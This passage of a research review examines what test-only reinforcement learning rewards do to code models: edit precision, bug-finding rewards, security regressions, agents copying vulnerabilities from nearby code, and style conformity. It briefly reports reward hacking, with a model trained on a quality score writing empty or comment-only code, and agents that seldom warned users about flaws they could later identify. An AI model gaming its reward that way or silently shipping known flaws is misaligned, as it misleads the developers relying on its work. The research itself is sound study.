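### What can stop the habit from spreading

The model has to write the check before training can reward it and before shared parameters can spread the habit to other tasks. Three visits to the 60 tested tasks produce 180 groups of programs. If 20% of the model's programs include the check, about 150 of those groups would contain at least one program with it. If only one program in a thousand includes it, one or two groups would.

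The habit may also reduce reward on other tasks. A common Python check, `if not x`, treats 0 as empty, so a model that adds it everywhere will break some programs that should accept 0. In the example, the gain on the tested tasks is 60 × 0.8 = 48. A drop of about 7 percentage points in the pass rate on the 700 tasks where empty input doesn't matter would cancel that gain.

Finally, the model may learn the check only for the kinds of task that had the test. It might check for empty lists in short functions but not in a large project. Hidden bugs persisted in the SWE-Gym runs without the new tests, which suggests that a habit can be slow to spread. The MBPP experiment gives the objection more support, because models trained on weak tests improved about as much on held-out tasks as models trained on stronger tests. But neither study examined whether a habit rewarded on some tasks also appears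 on tasks that don't reward it.

### What a plain test reward does to debugging

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) measured how much code a model changes when it repairs a bug, which the tests don't check. They trained Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 5,274 Python programs, each with a bug in a single line. They prompted the models to make minimal edits, but the reward in the plain GRPO runs depended only on whether the returned program passed its tests.

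The team then tested the models on 1,205 new buggy programs and 1,512 correct ones. The prompt always said that the code had errors, even when the program was correct. In the table, edit precision is the share of edited lines that the repair needed, and the last row for each model shows the results with an added reward for precision.

| Model and reward | Buggy programs repaired | Edit precision | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
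|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| 4B, tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| 4B, tests and precision | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| 9B, before training | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| 9B, tests only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| 9B, tests and precision | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
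| 27B, before training | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| 27B, tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| 27B, tests and precision | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

Training on tests alone made the models better at repairing new programs. It also made them less likely to break correct programs, although training had never included one. Both results support the objection because the ability to write working code carried over to a new situation.

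But the models also became more likely to edit correct programs, which Zhan and colleagues describe as hallucinating bugs. This happens partly because the prompt says there is a bug. When a different prompt allowed the models to return correct code unchanged, they did so much more often, but the models trained on tests still did so less often than the base models (51.5% against 71.0% at 9 billion parameters).

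The models probably changed correct code because they had learned in training to always make a change. Every program in training had a bug, so returning it unchanged always failed the tests, and the reward discouraged leaving the code alone on every task.

The paper's claim that a test reward makes models edit more has weaker support. The 4-billion-parameter model's average edit on the training programs grew from 3.94 lines to 8.28 during training. But on the held-out programs, the two smaller models edited fewer lines after training than before, and only the largest edited more. Edit precision fell for all three, though by only about 2 points for the mid-sized one.

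### A reward for necessary edits

PreciseCoder adds a score that can separate two passing repairs. The software calculates it in four steps:

1. It matches each block of lines that the model changed to a block in a reference repair.
2. It puts the model's block into the reference repair in place of the matching block and runs the tests. If they pass, the model gets credit for that fault.
3. It finds the smallest part of the model's block that still repairs the fault. These are the necessary lines, up to a limit slightly above the size of the reference edit.
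4. It divides the necessary lines by all the edited lines to get precision, and the repaired faults by all the faults to get recall. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, called F1, except that a program that passes all its tests counts as having full recall.

Suppose two programs both repair a one-line bug, but one changes only that line and the other changes eight. Both earn a test reward of 1. Their precision is 1 and 1/8, which gives F1 scores of 1 and 0.22. PreciseCoder gives the test result two thirds of the weight and F1 one third, so the rewards are 1 and 0.74 before the usual comparison within the group. In one training run, there were 51% of groups in which every program passed. A test reward alone would have had no effect on those groups, while the added F1 score could still favour the smaller repairs.

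The precision reward cut the average edit to about three lines and kept the pass rate close to or slightly above that of test-only training. The models also left correct programs unchanged more often than before training, though the new reward gave no direct credit for this. Zhan and colleagues repeated the runs for the two smaller models three times, and the improvements in precision were far larger than the variation between runs.

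Precise editing also carried over to unfamiliar bugs. On 484 tasks with bugs that spanned several lines or lay in larger projects, training with the precision reward raised edit precision by 17 to 20 points. Test-only training changed it by −2.7, +0.1 and −9.0 points for the three model sizes. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the issues before training, 28.1% after training on tests alone and 32.7% after training with the precision reward. Test-only training on one-line bugs therefore also seems to have helped a little with real issues.

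The team also tested the 27-billion-parameter model on repositories where the issue was already fixed. The base model broke 11.0% of them. Test-only training raised this share to 13.1%, and the precision reward lowered it to 8.9%.

Another of the team's experiments is close to the example with 60 tested tasks. They added 1,055 correct programs to the 5,274 buggy ones and rewarded the model for leaving the correct ones unchanged. The buggy programs, about five-sixths of the tasks, kept the plain test reward, which didn't depend on the size of a passing edit. On held-out buggy programs, the average edit was 3.8 lines for the smallest model, down from 13.8 with test-only training, and 5.9 for the middle one, down from 11.9. The models had therefore learned to make smaller edits even on the kind of task where the reward didn't favour them. However, they also repaired fewer of the buggy programs,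 by 4.5 and 2.6 percentage points respectively.

### Paying a model to expose a bug

Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded models for finding bugs instead of repairing them. Their code task uses MBPP functions, half of them correct and half with one small change that introduces a bug. The model can answer CORRECT, or answer BUGGY and give an input that exposes the bug. For example, one function returns the n-th term of an arithmetic progression, and the buggy version uses n − 2 where it should use n − 1. For the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, the correct function returns 9 and the buggy one returns 7, so this input is a valid counterexample.

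Answering CORRECT always earns 0.3, even for a buggy program, because the reward doesn't depend on whether that answer is right. So a buggy program that the model calls correct stands in for one whose bug the tests miss. Answering BUGGY earns a reward r if the counterexample works and nothing otherwise.

Looking for a bug in a faulty program earns an average reward of p × r, where p is the share of the model's counterexamples that work. Calling the program correct always earns 0.3. The payoff ratio in the table is p × r divided by 0.3, with p measured before reinforcement learning. The model is a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and its p was 0.735.

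| Payoff ratio | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2.0 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.0 | 93% | 45% |
| 1.25, trained on buggy programs only | 100% | 0% |

At a ratio of 0.95, the model had stopped calling held-out programs buggy by step 20 and had not started again by step 100. Once it rarely looked for counterexamples, training had almost nothing to reward. This is the sampling problem from the earlier example, except that here the reward removed a habit the model already had.

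At 1.25, looking for a bug in a faulty program got a higher average reward than the safe answer, yet the model still fell to 0% before climbing back to 39%. It fell because the other half of the training set was correct programs, on which only CORRECT was rewarded, and the training towards that answer carried over to the buggy programs. In a run without the correct programs, the fall disappeared, but within 30 steps the model called every correct held-out program buggy.

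Learning on one kind of program clearly affected the other, but much of the effect was a general tendency to give one answer rather than skill at telling good code from bad. The model did gain some skill at a ratio of 2.0, where it found more bugs without raising more false alarms. Its counterexamples on new problems also worked 80% of the time, up from 73%.

A second small model, Phi-3.5-mini, showed much the same pattern, but each setting had only one run. The experiment also doesn't measure whether a model that is better at finding bugs writes fewer of them.

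### Security and speed after training on tests alone

The rewards above affected the models' edit size and verdicts, sometimes by accident. Security flaws in ordinary programming tasks are closer to defects that the tests never expose. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) mainly study a reward that combines tests with automatic code analysis. For comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on tests alone and ran the same analysis on the code those models wrote.

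The SafeSQL tasks require database queries that depend on user input. A program that pastes the input straight into the query works for ordinary users, but an attacker can type text that changes the query (an SQL injection). Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 55 of 85 held-out tasks, and the analysis found no vulnerability in 50 of those programs. After training on tests alone, it solved 74, but only 3 of the programs were free of vulnerabilities.

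The table gives the share of working programs that also passed the analysis, calculated from the reported rates. SecCodePLT+ covers a wider range of security flaws, and APPS+ checks maintainability, such as whether a function declares its types.

| Tasks | 0.5B, before and after | 3B, before and after | 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL | 49% → 3% | 45% → 7% | 91% → 4% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 29% → 12% | 39% → 27% | 37% → 37% |
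| APPS+ | 25% → 30% | 20% → 20% | 18% → 18% |

Three of the results for the larger models are flat (APPS+ at both sizes and SecCodePLT+ at 7 billion parameters). We would expect this if training preserved the odds, although the models solved different tasks before and after training. The amount of good code can still increase when the share is flat. On SecCodePLT+, the 7-billion-parameter model solved many more tasks after training, so the number of its programs that worked and passed the security check rose from 18 to 47.

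Equal rewards don't explain the collapse on SafeSQL. Nearly all of the 7-billion-parameter model's working programs were secure at first, so the tendency of the more common passing program to become more common still should have favoured secure code. Something else in training must have favoured unsafe code. Unsafe code may have passed the tests more easily, but Yao and colleagues don't explain the decline. Their analysis errs towards flagging code as unsafe and may raise false alarms, but these would have to become far more common after training to account for a fall from 91% to 4%.

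There is less evidence about speed. *RLPF* (2026) trains models to write fast code. Its comparison model, trained only for correctness, solved 50.0% of the tasks but beat the baseline speed on 31.7%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, reports that 36.6% of that model's correct programs were slow, compared with 15.0% when speed was part of the reward. A test reward therefore leaves room for improvement in speed, but without a measurement from before training, we can't tell whether it made the programs slower.

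Adding a security reward doesn't guarantee more secure programs. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) first tested several kinds of feedback without training, by letting a model revise its code five times. When the feedback came from a language model that judged the source code, the share of programs rated secure by that model rose by 16 points, but hidden tests of function and security showed no gain. When the feedback came from software that ran attack scripts against the program and checked the results, the hidden tests showed a gain of 25.2 points. The attack-based feedback also worked better as a training reward than static analysis or a learned judge, though the training comparison had no run that used functional tests alone.

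Such measurements are rare. *Beyond Passing Tests* found that only 15 of 124 studies measured any quality that their method hadn't targeted.

### What "only" can mean

The claim that test rewards only push models to repair bugs that the tests can detect is wrong if it means that no other bug will ever become rarer. Rewarding restraint on a sixth of the tasks also increased it on the rest, and models trained on one-line bugs got better at real issues. The number of programs that are both working and secure can also rise without any reward for security, because more programs work.

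The claim holds if it means that a test reward puts no direct pressure on a model to fix bugs that the tests don't expose. Such a bug may become rarer as a side effect of training, or more common, as on SafeSQL, and the reward won't correct the change in either case. The relevant tests are those of the whole training set, because a model rewarded for adding a check on some tasks may also add it on others.

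It is still unclear how often models that learn an edge-case check on some tasks also use it on tasks whose training tests don't require it. An experiment could add a test for empty input to 60 of 300 relevant tasks, then use tests kept out of training to count empty-input failures on the other 240, but none of these studies did this.

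## How coding agents copy defects from the code around them

A coding agent that adds a feature to an existing project usually reads similar code first, and it often reuses what it finds. If the similar code has a security flaw, the copy will still work for ordinary users and pass any test that doesn't check for the flaw. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured this effect in recent agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The experiments kept the task the same and changed only the security of the related code. Every agent wrote less secure code when the related code was insecure.

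### The same task next to secure and insecure code

In 96 of the tasks, the agent builds a web backend, the part of a website that stores data and answers requests. These tasks cover 24 applications, each in four programming languages. The project already contains up to five finished applications. The new application doesn't depend on them, and the prompt doesn't mention them.

The team made a secure and an insecure version of each neighbouring application. Both versions passed all the functional tests, so a reward based on those tests would have been the same for both. In a third condition, the project had no neighbouring applications. The new backend counted as a success only if it passed its functional tests and withstood a set of automated attacks.

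The other tasks come from five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart-card library OpenSC. Each task starts from a known memory-safety bug, a fault that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. The team cut out the code around the bug and asked the agent to fill the gap. They described what the missing code should do but didn't mention the safety requirement.

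Each project had code elsewhere that did a similar job. For each of 20 tasks, the team prepared two copies of the project, one where the similar code followed a safe pattern and one where it didn't. They also confirmed that the project contained enough information to write a safe version.

A C or C++ solution counted as secure if the project still built and did not crash on an input known to trigger the original bug. This check is weaker than the one for backends, because code that passes it might still not do its job or might have a different flaw.

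In one OpenSC task, the agent has to build the path of a file on a smart card by adding two bytes to the path of its folder. Paths have a maximum length, so a safe program first checks that there is room. In both versions of the project, GPT-5.6 Sol copied the logic of an existing function that did the same job for another type of card. In one version, the existing function had the length check, so the new code had it too and was safe. In the other, both functions lacked the check, and the new code crashed.

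### How much the surrounding code mattered

The effect on backends was small. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of correct and secure programs, compared with having no neighbours. The loss for GPT-5.6 Sol and the gain for Claude Opus 5 are calculated from other figures that Sun and colleagues report.

| Agent's model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
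|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

Each agent attempted every backend task three times, which gives 288 programs per condition. The drop for Opus 5 is only six programs, and any one of the three drops could be due to chance. But another comparison supports the same conclusion. When the prompt asked agents to follow the existing style, five neighbours had a larger effect than one with all three models, whether the effect was good or bad.

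The effect was much larger in the C and C++ projects, where the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure than when it was secure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points across five models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap. It made five attempts at each of 20 tasks in each version of the projects, and 91 of its 100 solutions were secure in the secure version, compared with 42 of 100 in the insecure version. That difference is too large to attribute to chance.

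The team chose tasks where the project contained similar code to copy, so the 35.4 points are not an estimate for everyday programming. Of 1,507 known bugs, 804 had a fix within a single function, and only 253 of those had sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the project. The team reviewed about 50 of the 253 by hand and kept 20.

The figure also combines the harm from insecure code with the benefit from secure code. The team couldn't separate the two by running these tasks without any related code, because the missing part depends on the rest of the project. They could do this for the backend tasks, where the harm was a little under half of the gap.

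Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger for C and C++ because those tasks force the agent to study the surrounding code. This is plausible, but the two sets of tasks also differ in programming language, type of flaw, and how closely the existing code resembles what the agent has to write.

### Particular flaws, not general carelessness

Insecure surrounding code might make an agent's code worse in one of two ways. The agent might copy a particular flaw, or it might match the low standard of the whole project, much as a pretrained model continues a sloppy file with more sloppy code. In the second case, the agent would also introduce flaws that the surrounding code doesn't have.

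To compare these explanations, the team chose neighbouring code whose flaws couldn't occur in the new application. This code had a small and inconsistent effect on security, even when the agent was told to follow the existing style. In another test, the team gave the neighbouring code only one kind of security flaw. That kind became more common in the new code, while other kinds changed little. The increase was clearest for weak protection of login details, access to files outside the permitted folder and unsafe handling of users' text in web pages.

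The agents therefore seem to use similar code as a template. In the Codex experiment, by contrast, even buggy solutions to other problems made the model's next solution worse. But the backend effects are small even when the flaws match, so the study could have missed a general decline of a point or two.

### Asking agents to follow the style or to take care

People who work on a shared codebase often want new code to match the old code. When the researchers added an instruction to follow the existing structure and style, the C and C++ gap grew for every model, to between 39 and 55 points. For backends, the instruction increased both the benefit of secure neighbours and the harm of insecure ones. The drop for GLM 5.3 doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points.

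The team also tried warning the models to be careful with existing code and not to copy bugs from it. In the C and C++ tasks, the warning narrowed the gap for all five models but did not close it for any of them. In the backend tasks, it brought Opus 5 back to its level without neighbouring code, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.

With the warning, agents also gained less from secure neighbouring code than they did with the style instruction. The warning seems to have made them rely less on existing code in general. Ideally, they would copy the length check and leave out the flaw.

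A third instruction asked the agent to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, without mentioning existing code. This reminder substantially improved backends even when there was no neighbouring code, and it narrowed the C and C++ gap for every model. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time in the secure version of the projects, but only 68% of the time in the insecure version. Across all five models, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained with either the warning or the reminder.

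### Whether the agents could have avoided the flaw

Codex may have written bad code after buggy examples because it was unable to do better, and Chen and colleagues couldn't rule this out. There is stronger evidence that the newer agents could do better. In the insecure projects, the general reminder about security raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions from 42% to 68%. The reminder didn't identify the flaw or explain how to avoid it, so the model must already have been able to write many of the safe versions.

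When an agent's solution reproduced the security bug, the team also asked the agent to review the code it had just written. In a separate copy of the conversation, they asked it to explain why it had written the code that way.

| Agent's model | Found the flaw when asked to review | Cited similar flawed code when asked to explain | Warned the user unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
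| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |
| Average | 69.9% | 76.5% | 3.9% |

A review counted only if it identified the specific bug, so a vague caution about memory safety didn't count. The last column comes from a separate analysis of the agents' closing messages, which also covered Claude Opus 5 (5.9%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (0%).

The agents that found the flaw in review may not have noticed it while writing the code. Asking whether code contains bugs prompts a search for them, and finding a missing check in finished code may be easier than remembering to include it. The team also asked only agents whose code was insecure, so we don't know how often the same agents would have reported a bug in safe code. In about 30% of the reviews, the agent missed the flaw, so lack of skill probably explains some of the failures.

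A model's explanation of why it did something can be a plausible story made up afterwards. Here, the experiment supports the agents' explanations, because changing the similar code changed what they wrote.

Memory may also help explain the gap, but it can't fully explain it, because the same model attempted the same task in both versions of a project. The projects are public, so the models may have seen them in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch a project's original source code in half of its runs, but every attempt failed because it had no network access. GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of its recorded reasoning.

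### Bugs from the draft and bugs from memory

Earlier studies used models that only continued a piece of code, without exploring a project or running anything. These studies distinguish several ways an old bug can end up in new code.

A model can continue a draft that contains a bug without fixing it. In 2023, Dinh and colleagues took the first part of correct HumanEval solutions and reversed one operator, for example by replacing a plus with a minus. CodeGen-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, completed 54.9% of the programs correctly from the original code but only 3.1% from the altered code. It did better with no starting code than with the altered code, solving 9.3%.

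This was a harsh test because the model could only add code after the error, not correct it. A different continuation could still have rescued some programs, but in about 90% of the cases with a failure, the model's usual continuation stayed the same. In those cases, the model had failed to adjust to the bug in the draft rather than copied it into new code.

Dinh and colleagues also tried rewriting the most suspicious line before the model continued. This raised the success rate on altered drafts to 24.9% but lowered it on the original drafts from 54.9% to 49.6%, because the method sometimes changed correct code. The warning to coding agents similarly reduced the use of good code as well as bad.

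A model can also reproduce a bug that isn't in the code it is given. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* collected 546 bugs that Java programmers had fixed. It gave seven models the code leading up to each faulty line and compared the line each model wrote next with the buggy and fixed versions. On average, 151 of a model's lines were closer to the fix, 149 were closer to the bug, and the rest resembled neither.

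Among the lines closer to the bug, the share that matched it exactly ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o. Combining the counts for the seven models gives about 40%, slightly less than the paper's overall figure of 44.44%. The comparison is also based only on the text of a single line, without running the code, so some lines that resemble a bug but don't match it exactly may be correct.

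When a model reproduces a bug exactly, that suggests it memorised the bug, but the mistake can also be a natural one to write. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) examined this by searching Stack-v2, a public collection of training code, for 16,899 one-line Java bugs and their fixes. Stack-v2 contained neither the bug nor the fix in 67% of cases, only the fix in 14%, only the bug in 7%, and both in 13%.

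Models trained on this collection then had five attempts at each line. They reproduced the buggy version more often than the fixed one in every group, even when neither version had been in the collection, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. It does contribute, because the models wrote the bug most often when it was the only version they had seen. Having seen only the fix helped very little. Model size, from 3 to 15 billion parameters, made little difference.

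Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that a model can "know" that the fix is more likely and still write the bug, but this depends on how one reads the model's probabilities. In the pairs where StarCoder2-7B had seen only the bug, the fix comes out as more likely 78% of the time if we compare the least likely token in each version, but only 44% of the time if we compare how predictable each line is as a whole. The coding agents' reviews are better evidence that a model can recognise a bug it has just written.

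The models in *Model See, Model Do?* had been pretrained but not trained with reinforcement learning on tests. The tendency to write familiar bugs therefore exists before any test reward, which is an assumption of the argument.

### What this adds to the argument about test rewards

Sun and colleagues show that heavily trained agents still match bad code with bad code, at least when ordinary tests don't expose the flaws. People had hoped that test rewards would stop this. Even agents that can often find a flaw when asked still copy it, so inability alone doesn't explain the habit.

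We would expect this if a copied flaw and a safe version earn the same test reward, as they would have under the functional tests for the backend tasks.

But the study doesn't show that test rewards caused the copying or failed to reduce it. The models' developers publish little about training, so we don't know how many training tasks involved existing code or what the tests checked. Nobody compared the same model before and after training on tests. Such training may have greatly reduced the copying, and the gaps of 25 to 49 points may be what remains.

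Other causes could produce the same result. Developers may also reward models directly for matching a project's conventions. The software that connects a model to a project may include instructions to follow existing code. Copying may also be a good way to pass tests, because code in a working project is usually right. In that case, a test reward would strengthen the habit of copying, including when the existing code has a flaw that the tests miss.

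Sun and colleagues recommend that developers include many training tasks in which the existing code is vulnerable. If the argument about test rewards is right, these tasks will help only if the reward can detect the vulnerability. With ordinary functional tests, the model would get more practice at copying flaws and be rewarded for it.

They also warn that copied flaws could build up, since each one becomes another example for the next agent to follow. This is more plausible because five neighbours had a larger effect than one. However, the experiments cover only a single contribution to a project, and in real projects people and review tools remove some flaws.

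### An experiment that would isolate the test reward

To find out what test rewards do to copying, researchers would need a model whose training they control. They could start with an open model that can follow instructions but has had no reinforcement learning on code, and proceed as follows:

1. Before training, measure how often the model copies flaws, using the same tasks next to flawed code, next to safe code and with no related code. The tasks that Sun and colleagues have published could serve for this.
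2. Train several copies of the model on a different set of projects that contain flawed code, with ordinary tests that accept both the copied flaw and a safe version.
3. Train further copies on the same projects for the same number of updates, but add tests that reject the copied flaw.
4. Train a last group with ordinary tests on tasks that have no related code to copy, to see what reinforcement learning does to copying in general.
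5. Repeat the original measurement on all the trained models, with hidden tests for both function and security. Include some kinds of flaw that none of the training tests could detect.

The important figure is the share of working programs that have the copied flaw. The share of all programs that both work and have the flaw would be misleading, since it can rise just because more programs work, as in the log example.

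If the argument is right, the share of working programs that contain the flaw should stay about the same when training uses a KL penalty and ordinary tests, which don't check for the flaw. The share should fall when the tests reject the flaw. Without the penalty, it could also rise under ordinary tests, because training tends to make the more common of two passing programs even more common. If the share falls under ordinary tests too, the model is extending good habits to flaws that the tests don't check. If it rises after training on tasks with flawed code nearby, but not after training on tasks with nothing to copy, the test reward is teaching the model to copy.

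## Style and conventions: what tests ignore and what rewards favour

A coding agent that follows existing code usually picks up harmless conventions, such as how a project names its functions or words its error messages. Most tests check only what a program does, so many of these choices don't affect a test reward. But some rewards favour code that resembles what the project's developers wrote, and these can also favour the developers' mistakes.

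### Properties that don't change the output

Suppose the helper in the log example has the name `last_rows`. A model could write the new function in either of these ways:

```python
def recent_entries(log, n):
    return last_rows(log, n)    # calls the helper

def recent_entries(log, n):
    return log[-n:]             # repeats the helper's code
```

Both versions give the same output for every input, so no test of behaviour can distinguish them. But if a programmer later fixes the fault at n = 0 in `last_rows`, the version that calls this helper is fixed too, while the version that repeats its code keeps the fault.

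Unit tests can also miss complexity. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so it rises with every extra decision. A function with many paths is harder to read and change than one with few, but both can pass the same tests. Variable names, how deeply loops and conditions are nested, and how code is divided into functions don't affect the output either, though a test may fail if a name it uses changes.

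### Whether quality rises with the pass rate

*Benchmarking the Titans* (Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad, 2026) found almost no relationship between whether code is correct and how well it is written, so tests that check only correctness can't be relied on to favour quality as well. Four models each wrote C# solutions to 85 HumanEval problems. Across the 340 programs, the correlation between correctness and quality score was 0.075.

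This is weak evidence that correctness and quality are independent. Only 16 of the 340 programs failed any tests, so correctness hardly varied. The quality score also includes correctness as one of its five parts, and the models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3) are old. Comparing two of the models is more useful. GPT-4's programs had an average complexity of 5.2 and Claude's only 2.5, yet both styles passed nearly all their tests, with averages of 96.4% for GPT-4 and 98.3% for Claude.

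Newer evidence, however, links correctness to code quality. *Beyond Passing Tests* compared thirteen current models on contest problems published after July 1, 2026. Models that solved more problems also wrote code with fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.96) and got better marks from a language model judge (0.90). The correlation with speed was only 0.22.

The two results are compatible because one compares individual programs and the other compares whole models. The newer result doesn't show that a test reward makes code cleaner, because strong models differ from weak ones in size, data and every stage of training, and some of their developers may reward quality directly. The before-and-after comparison by Yao and colleagues is more direct evidence. It found that the share of working programs that passed a maintainability check stayed flat for the two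 larger models.

### Agents' code beside the developers' code

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models with human developers on real Python projects. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a project and has a later version as its target, on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of changes) ahead. One agent turns the failing tests into a short list of requirements and another edits the code. They repeat this up to 20 times.

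On the tasks the models solved, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the developers on Pylint, a program that checks Python code for style faults and likely errors. All 20 did worse than the developers on the maintainability index, which reflects deeper properties such as complexity. The models seem to have learned visible rules, like line length and naming, better than how to organise code.

The models also changed fewer lines than the developers did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the developers' extra lines went into better structure. That may be partly true, but the prompt limited the editing agent to necessary changes, and the developers' version contains months of work, some of which the tests may not require. Either would make the models' patches shorter than the developers', regardless of the models' training.

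Other agents write too much code. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes SlopCodeBench, an experiment in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Their code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source projects, and its structure got worse in 77% of the runs. Asking for good quality made the agents' initial code better but didn't slow the decline.

Tests can detect bad structure if an agent has to keep building on its own code. *SWE-CI* measures how much of the gap in passing tests an agent has closed after each round, then averages the results, giving round i a weight of γ^i. Suppose one agent closes 70% of the gap in the first of three rounds and gets no further, while another reaches 30%, 70% and 100%. With γ = 1, the first agent scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.67. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, and the second scores higher, by 0.81 to 0.70.

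Chen and colleagues use this score only for evaluation. As a training reward, it could somewhat encourage well-organised code, because a messy program makes later rounds harder. It would still not penalise bad structure that never interfered with a later task.

### What happens when training rewards quality

Rewarding quality directly with a simple score lets a model do well by submitting an empty file, which has no long functions, unused variables or security flaws. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Yao and colleagues found that a model trained on quality alone exploited this by writing empty code or only comments, so their main reward also requires the program to pass tests.

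This kind of collapse isn't inevitable. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly refining a whole draft instead of adding one token at a time. They compared a test reward with several rewards that never run the program. The table shows results for one model, DiffuCoder. A problem counts as solved only if three separate attempts all pass.

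| Training reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9% | 60.8% | 14.9% |
| Pylint score | 67.1% | 61.7% | 15.5% |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 65.7% | 60.2% | 13.8% |
| Valid syntax only | 52.0% | 58.3% | 7.3% |

The Pylint reward led to more working programs than the test reward did, although the difference was large only on HumanEval. Pylint probably helped because the model failed most of its training tasks. When every attempt fails, a test reward gives a near miss the same score as nonsense, but Pylint can still score an attempt higher for having fewer undefined names. Ouyang and colleagues found smaller and less consistent benefits for the other model, Dream-Coder. The result supports using Pylint to train struggling models, but it provides little evidence about strong models that already pass most tests.

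Combining tests with an analyser's score is safer, but the benefits may be narrow. *Beyond Passing Tests* trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4 this way and cut maintainability warnings by about 14 and 15 per thousand lines. It also had the original models write four programs per task and kept the one that came first in a ranking based largely on an analyser. The trained models still produced fewer warnings. But on a five-point scale, a language-model judge's scores for the two methods differed by at most 0.17 points, and human raters preferred the trained models by only 0.07 points, with a margin of error of 0.26.

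The combined reward may also make code less correct. After training with it, the larger Gemma model scored about 8 to 11 points lower than before on HumanEval+, which has many more tests than the original HumanEval. The same drop didn't appear on the newer contest problems. The model may have memorised some HumanEval answers, or its starting score of 96% may have left little room for any change except a drop.

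A reward from a judge of readability could teach models to write longer code, though the review found no study that measured this. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites earlier research in which training on human preferences mostly taught models to write longer answers. Rewards from an analyser alone push models the other way, towards short or empty code.

### Tests that require the developers' own wording

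When a reward doesn't depend on style, a model keeps the habits it already has. A reward can also favour following the developers' conventions, and the clearest evidence for this comes from ordinary tests.

In one SWE-Gym task, the model has to make pandas warn users who pass JSON text directly to `read_json`. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the test requires the exact sentence that the pandas developers later wrote. In one training group, all eight attempts added a warning. The two that reproduced the developers' sentence passed, and four others failed only because they worded it differently. The two passing attempts scored 0.75 above the group's average and the other six scored 0.25 below it, so training pushed the model towards that sentence and away from fixes that were just as good.

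The model returned to this task six times across two runs. In total, eight attempts earned a reward and 15 others failed only the test that checks the warning's wording. When Zhang and colleagues removed the wording check, 11 of the 15 passed. In the successful attempts, the model may have remembered the sentence from pretraining or guessed it from other warnings in pandas, and the reward is the same either way.

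Of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks that the team judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects at least one correct fix. To confirm that a suspect test did this, a coding agent wrote a fix that followed the issue but differed from the developers' version in the disputed detail, and the software ran the tests on it. In about half of the cases, the tests required behaviour that the issue hadn't asked for. They required exact text, unspecified interfaces and arbitrary design choices in about a fifth of cases each.

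The 55% excludes details that an agent could work out by reading the project, such as a naming convention. A test that enforces such a detail is fair, but it also rewards conformity. The 55% may also be somewhat too high, because when two members of the team checked 45 of the disputed requirements without seeing the audit's verdicts, both agreed that the issue and code did not settle 33 of them.

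Often, the model fails only because the issue leaves out a detail. In another task from the moto library, the agent has to raise an error when someone removes a permission that doesn't exist, and the test also checks for a particular error message. The model failed all eight attempts at the original task, then passed seven of eight after the team added a sentence with the message to the issue.

These tests affect training only when some attempts at a task pass and others fail. Of the groups of attempts with differing rewards, 19.5% came from tasks that the model sometimes solved despite such a test. On 20 of these tasks, the team could remove every disputed check and rerun the tests. About 30% of the failed attempts then passed, and 26 of the 49 groups with differing rewards contained at least one of these attempts.

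In those groups, the reward partly measured how closely a patch matched an unstated choice. Removing or repairing such tasks improved held-out scores, so the effect goes beyond wording. But the experiment didn't measure whether the models became more inclined to imitate developers in general. To benefit on other tasks, a model would need a broader habit, such as recalling a project's later source code, because knowing one exact warning helps with only one task.

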